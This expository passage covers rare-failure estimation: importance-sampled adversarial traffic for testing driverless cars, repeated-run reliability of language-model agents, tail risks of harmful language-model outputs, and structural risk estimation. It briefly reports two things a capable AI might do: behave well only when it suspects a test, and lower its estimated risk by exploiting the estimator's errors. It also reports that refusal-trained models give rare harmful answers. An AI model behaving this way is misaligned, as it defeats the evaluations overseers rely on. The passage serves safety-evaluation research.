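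Ordinary reinforcement learning couldn't train this network because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. Feng and colleagues identified the critical moments using a danger measure, an upper estimate of the chance of a crash within about the next second. They deleted the rest and joined the critical moments together, so that the reward at the end of an episode passes directly from each critical moment to the one before it. Liu and Feng's theorem on discarding ordinary data is based on this approach.

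They first tried it on a simpler task, in which the network controlled the eight nearest cars and earned a reward for causing a crash. The method removed 80.5% of episodes completely and 99.3% of all time steps. The network learned to cause crashes from the remaining data, but never improved when trained on the full data.

Causing as many crashes as possible isn't the same as measuring how often they occur. For measurement, Feng and colleagues used the reward

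r(x) = −I(x) × W_π(x) × W_b(x).

I(x) is 1 if episode x ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. W_π is the episode's importance weight under π, the policy being trained, and W_b is its weight under the policy that collects the training data. Averaged over the collected data, this reward equals minus the mean square of I(x)W_π under π. The mean of I(x)W_π is the true crash rate for any π, so maximising the reward minimises the variance of I(x)W_π.

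The network learns from data that a separate, fixed policy collects. When Feng and colleagues let the network collect its own data, the finished test environment underestimated the crash rate, even though the increasing frequency of crashes during training had looked like progress.

In the basic simulation, a car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed in about one in 6 million natural tests, but in one in 310 tests among the trained cars. Natural testing needed 190 million runs to reach the chosen precision, while the accelerated method needed about 91,000 on average, or 2,100 times fewer. At these crash rates, the natural tests would have included about 30 crashes and the accelerated tests about 290. The accelerated method needs more crashes because their weights are unequal, but each test is about 20,000 times as likely to produce one.

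Feng and colleagues also used the weighted results to check crash types, crash severity and near misses, comparing 234 million natural tests with about 3 million accelerated ones. They reused the trained traffic for a different driving model, without retraining, and still got an accurate estimate about 1,000 times faster. This is encouraging, but a car with very different weaknesses might need traffic trained differently.

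The track tests used a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a 4 km highway track and on the urban streets of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site. The other vehicles existed only in a simulator that tracked the real car's movements, so collisions with them caused no damage. Across the simulations and track tests, the reported speed-up ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 times. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* puts the saving at 99.99% of test miles, a factor of 10,000.

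These factors measure how quickly the method reproduces the answer its own traffic model would eventually give, not whether that model is right. According to the US National Science Foundation article *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*, the study mainly varied moving objects and road layout, and weather was a possible extension. A car that fails only in fog could therefore do very well in these tests.

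### A driving test in two parts

In 2025, the Michigan group (Liu and colleagues) built this method into a two-part test that an outside body could give to any driverless car. The Driver Licensing Test measures performance in known situations, and the Driving Intelligence Test is used to estimate the overall crash rate and look for unknown problems.

The licensing test has 14 scenarios, such as another car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing, which together represent 71.5% of crashes in the kind of urban driving under test. For cut-ins, Liu and colleagues took 11,701 examples from real driving and calculated how hard the car would have to brake in each possible case. They graded each case's danger by how often human drivers brake that hard, and excluded cases that would require harder braking than any human had managed. The car attempts each case three times, and a single collision fails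 the scenario.

Autoware.Universe, a newer version of the software from the track tests, passed six of the 14 scenarios in simulation. It avoided pedestrians on a marked crossing in all 50 cases, but hit pedestrians who crossed elsewhere in 26 of 33. A test with only marked crossings would have missed these collisions. The software also failed all 51 cases in which an oncoming car drifted into its lane.

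A pass is also limited evidence. The car got through all 40 car-following cases, or 120 runs. If the runs were independent draws, the upper bound on its failure probability would be 2.5% for the test's mix of cases, not for everyday traffic.

For the intelligence test, the car drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity among cars that sometimes behaved dangerously. The weighted crash rate was about three per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also revealed a fault that nobody had been looking for. If another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a certain position, the car replanned its path and then got stuck. Autoware's developers fixed the problem after Liu and colleagues reported it.

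Liu and colleagues also checked the simulator against real crash records. With only simulated human drivers, it produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types and locations was similar to that in Ann Arbor. These matches are much better evidence of the simulator's accuracy than realistic-looking traffic, but they can't show that people would treat a driverless car as they treat each other.

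In the real-car tests, a Tesla running its Full Self-Driving software passed all ten cases on the track, five in each of two scenarios. Ten passes out of ten are compatible with a failure probability of up to 26% at 95% confidence (the 3/n rule gives a slightly higher figure for such small samples). Liu and colleagues present these runs only to show that the test works with a real vehicle.

### Repeated runs of language-model agents

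A language-model agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so a single run can misrepresent its reliability. Researchers often report both pass@k, the share of tasks that the agent completes at least once in k attempts, and pass^k, the share that it completes in all k attempts.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that an agent that operates a computer completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts (pass@10), but only about 36% all ten times (pass^10). So on roughly two tasks in five, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. An agent with a steady 90% chance of success on every task would also have a pass^10 of about 35%, but its pass@10 would be almost 100%.

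In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times, and repeated the tests with reworded instructions, changed data formats and faulty tools. They measured consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Five successes or five failures give a consistency of 1, but four successes out of five give 0.36.

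Over those two years or so, accuracy rose a lot, but overall reliability rose only a little. Most models performed well even when the tools failed 20% of the time, yet rewording an instruction could make some of them perform worse. Recent models broke safety rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Their separate safety score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity. This score can also hide such an agent, because one with the most severe kind of violation in 1% of runs scores 0.99, the same as one with the mildest kind in 4%. A reader therefore needs to see the probability and the average severity separately, and Rabanser and colleagues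 report both.

Five runs are enough to show that an agent is erratic, but too few to reliably catch one that fails disastrously on rare occasions. Even if all five runs of a task succeed, the failure probability could be as high as 45% (the 95% upper confidence bound).

Some failures can be reduced with fairly simple fixes. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *FIRE: Failure-Informed Runtime Engineering for Reliable Language-Model Agents*, recorded the situations that came just before failures, then gave the agent an extra instruction or blocked an action whenever one recurred. The strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models they tested completed 73.6% of programming tasks twice in a row with this method, up from 64.4%. The share it completed at least once changed by only 1.2 points, so the gain was mostly in consistency. Agarwal and Jain work for a company that sells reliability tools, and their method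 requires somebody to have already seen the failure.

### Rare outputs from language models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that testing a model with one response per request can miss rare harmful answers. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small models that had been trained to refuse them. One of these, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times.

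The share of requests with at least one harmful answer is very sensitive to mistakes by the automatic judge that labelled the answers. If the judge wrongly labelled one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of requests with only safe answers would appear to have a harmful one. The estimated probability of a harmful answer to each request is more informative, because the same error rate would raise it by only 0.01 percentage points.

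To estimate these probabilities efficiently, Angell and colleagues shift the model's internal activations so that harmful answers become more common, then correct the estimate with importance weights. They keep the altered model close to the original, for example by having the original finish an answer the altered one began. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that an innocuous rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to what users will encounter.

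A developer therefore needs to generalise from the test requests to those that people will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this by estimating the probability of a bad response to each test request, fitting a trend to the highest probabilities, and extending it to forecast for many more requests, perhaps billions. The forecast relies on the test requests being representative of future use, and on the test reaching far enough into the tail for the trend to continue. A new kind of request could break both assumptions.

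### Estimating failures that nobody has found

All of these methods need to produce some failures, even if only in an altered model. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the AI alignment organisation Alignment Research Center, argues that this won't always be possible. Users may try inputs that the testers didn't think of, or search harder than the testers did. A sufficiently capable AI might also behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested.

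Their alternative is to work out the probability of a failure from the structure of the network. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling. One version of the method describes the inputs as a probability distribution and approximates how each layer of the network transforms it. The distribution at the last layer gives an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, so nobody has to find an input that causes one.

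Independence is a strong assumption. If all 20 features share a cause, as wind, rain and power cuts do in a storm, they could be active together on 1% of inputs, and the estimate would be wrong by a factor of 10³⁸. The method also needs a reliable way to recognise a catastrophe, which the Alignment Research Center doesn't yet know how to build. When the center published the proposal, its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments.

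Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran the first test on small language models. The rare event was the model outputting a particular word or word fragment next. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produce this output, did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activations, and both did better than random sampling.

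*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found, however, that for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, the search often failed to find any suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. The paper proposes dividing the rare event into a series of less rare ones. For a flood, one could estimate the chance that the river reaches two metres, then the chance that it reaches three metres given that it has reached two, and so on. Multiplying these chances gives the chance of the flood, so six steps of one in ten each give one in a million. The method does this with the model's activations, moving step by step toward those that produce the target output.

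The best method depended on how much overestimates and underestimates each mattered. When they mattered about equally, the new method beat the strongest existing one on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates mattered much more, the existing method could do better because its estimates tended to be too high. Parulekar and Liu suggest that this tendency may be preferable when checking for possible catastrophes.

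The structural approach has since had a clear success, though on much simpler networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any input. The method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using about as much computation as N random samples. Those samples would probably have included no examples of such rare events.

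The result applies to wide, untrained networks with random weights. Training creates structure that the approximation ignores, and the researchers expect extending the result to trained networks to be much harder. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes their longer-term plan, which is to build a reliable estimator of catastrophic risk and train a model until its estimated risk is acceptably small. The estimator would have to remain accurate during that training, since a model can also lower its estimated risk by exploiting the estimator's errors.

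### What a test report should state

A single score can't show an operator where the remaining risk is. The table gives an invented report for the delivery agent, with 95% bounds.

| Item | Result | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Event rate | One flood per 1,000 trips, from river records | At most 1 in 700 |
| Performance given the event | No failures in 3,000 simulated floods | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| Held-out events | 3 failures in 300 floods with unfamiliar gauges | At most 2.6% |
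| False alarms | Long road taken on 2% of dry trips | |
| Ordinary performance | Average return of 10.98 and no failures in 300,000 dry trips | At most 1 failure in 100,000 |
| Simulator validation | Correct about the bridge on 19 of 20 past days of high water | Wrong on at most 22% |

On familiar routes, multiplying the upper bound on the flood rate by the upper bound on the failure rate in flood tests gives at most one flood failure in 700,000 trips. The bound for failures on dry trips is seven times higher, so the operator would learn more from testing dry trips than from simulating another 3,000 floods. On a route with unfamiliar gauges, the bound for flood failures is about one in 27,000 trips, so the operator may want to start there with a person in charge.

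The simulator check limits how far these results can be trusted. Twenty days of high water are too few to rule out a simulator that is wrong about one such day in five. Such errors may not matter for an agent that stays off the bridge at every high reading, but they matter a great deal for one that has learned to cross when the simulated deck stays dry.

The test measures false alarms and average return to detect an agent that never crosses. Such an agent would take the long road on 100% of dry trips and earn 10 on each.

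Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests as conditions change and setting stricter requirements for agents that act without human review. The next report also needs held-out floods from new gauges, because the old gauges become part of the agent's training once the developer has used the three failures to improve it.
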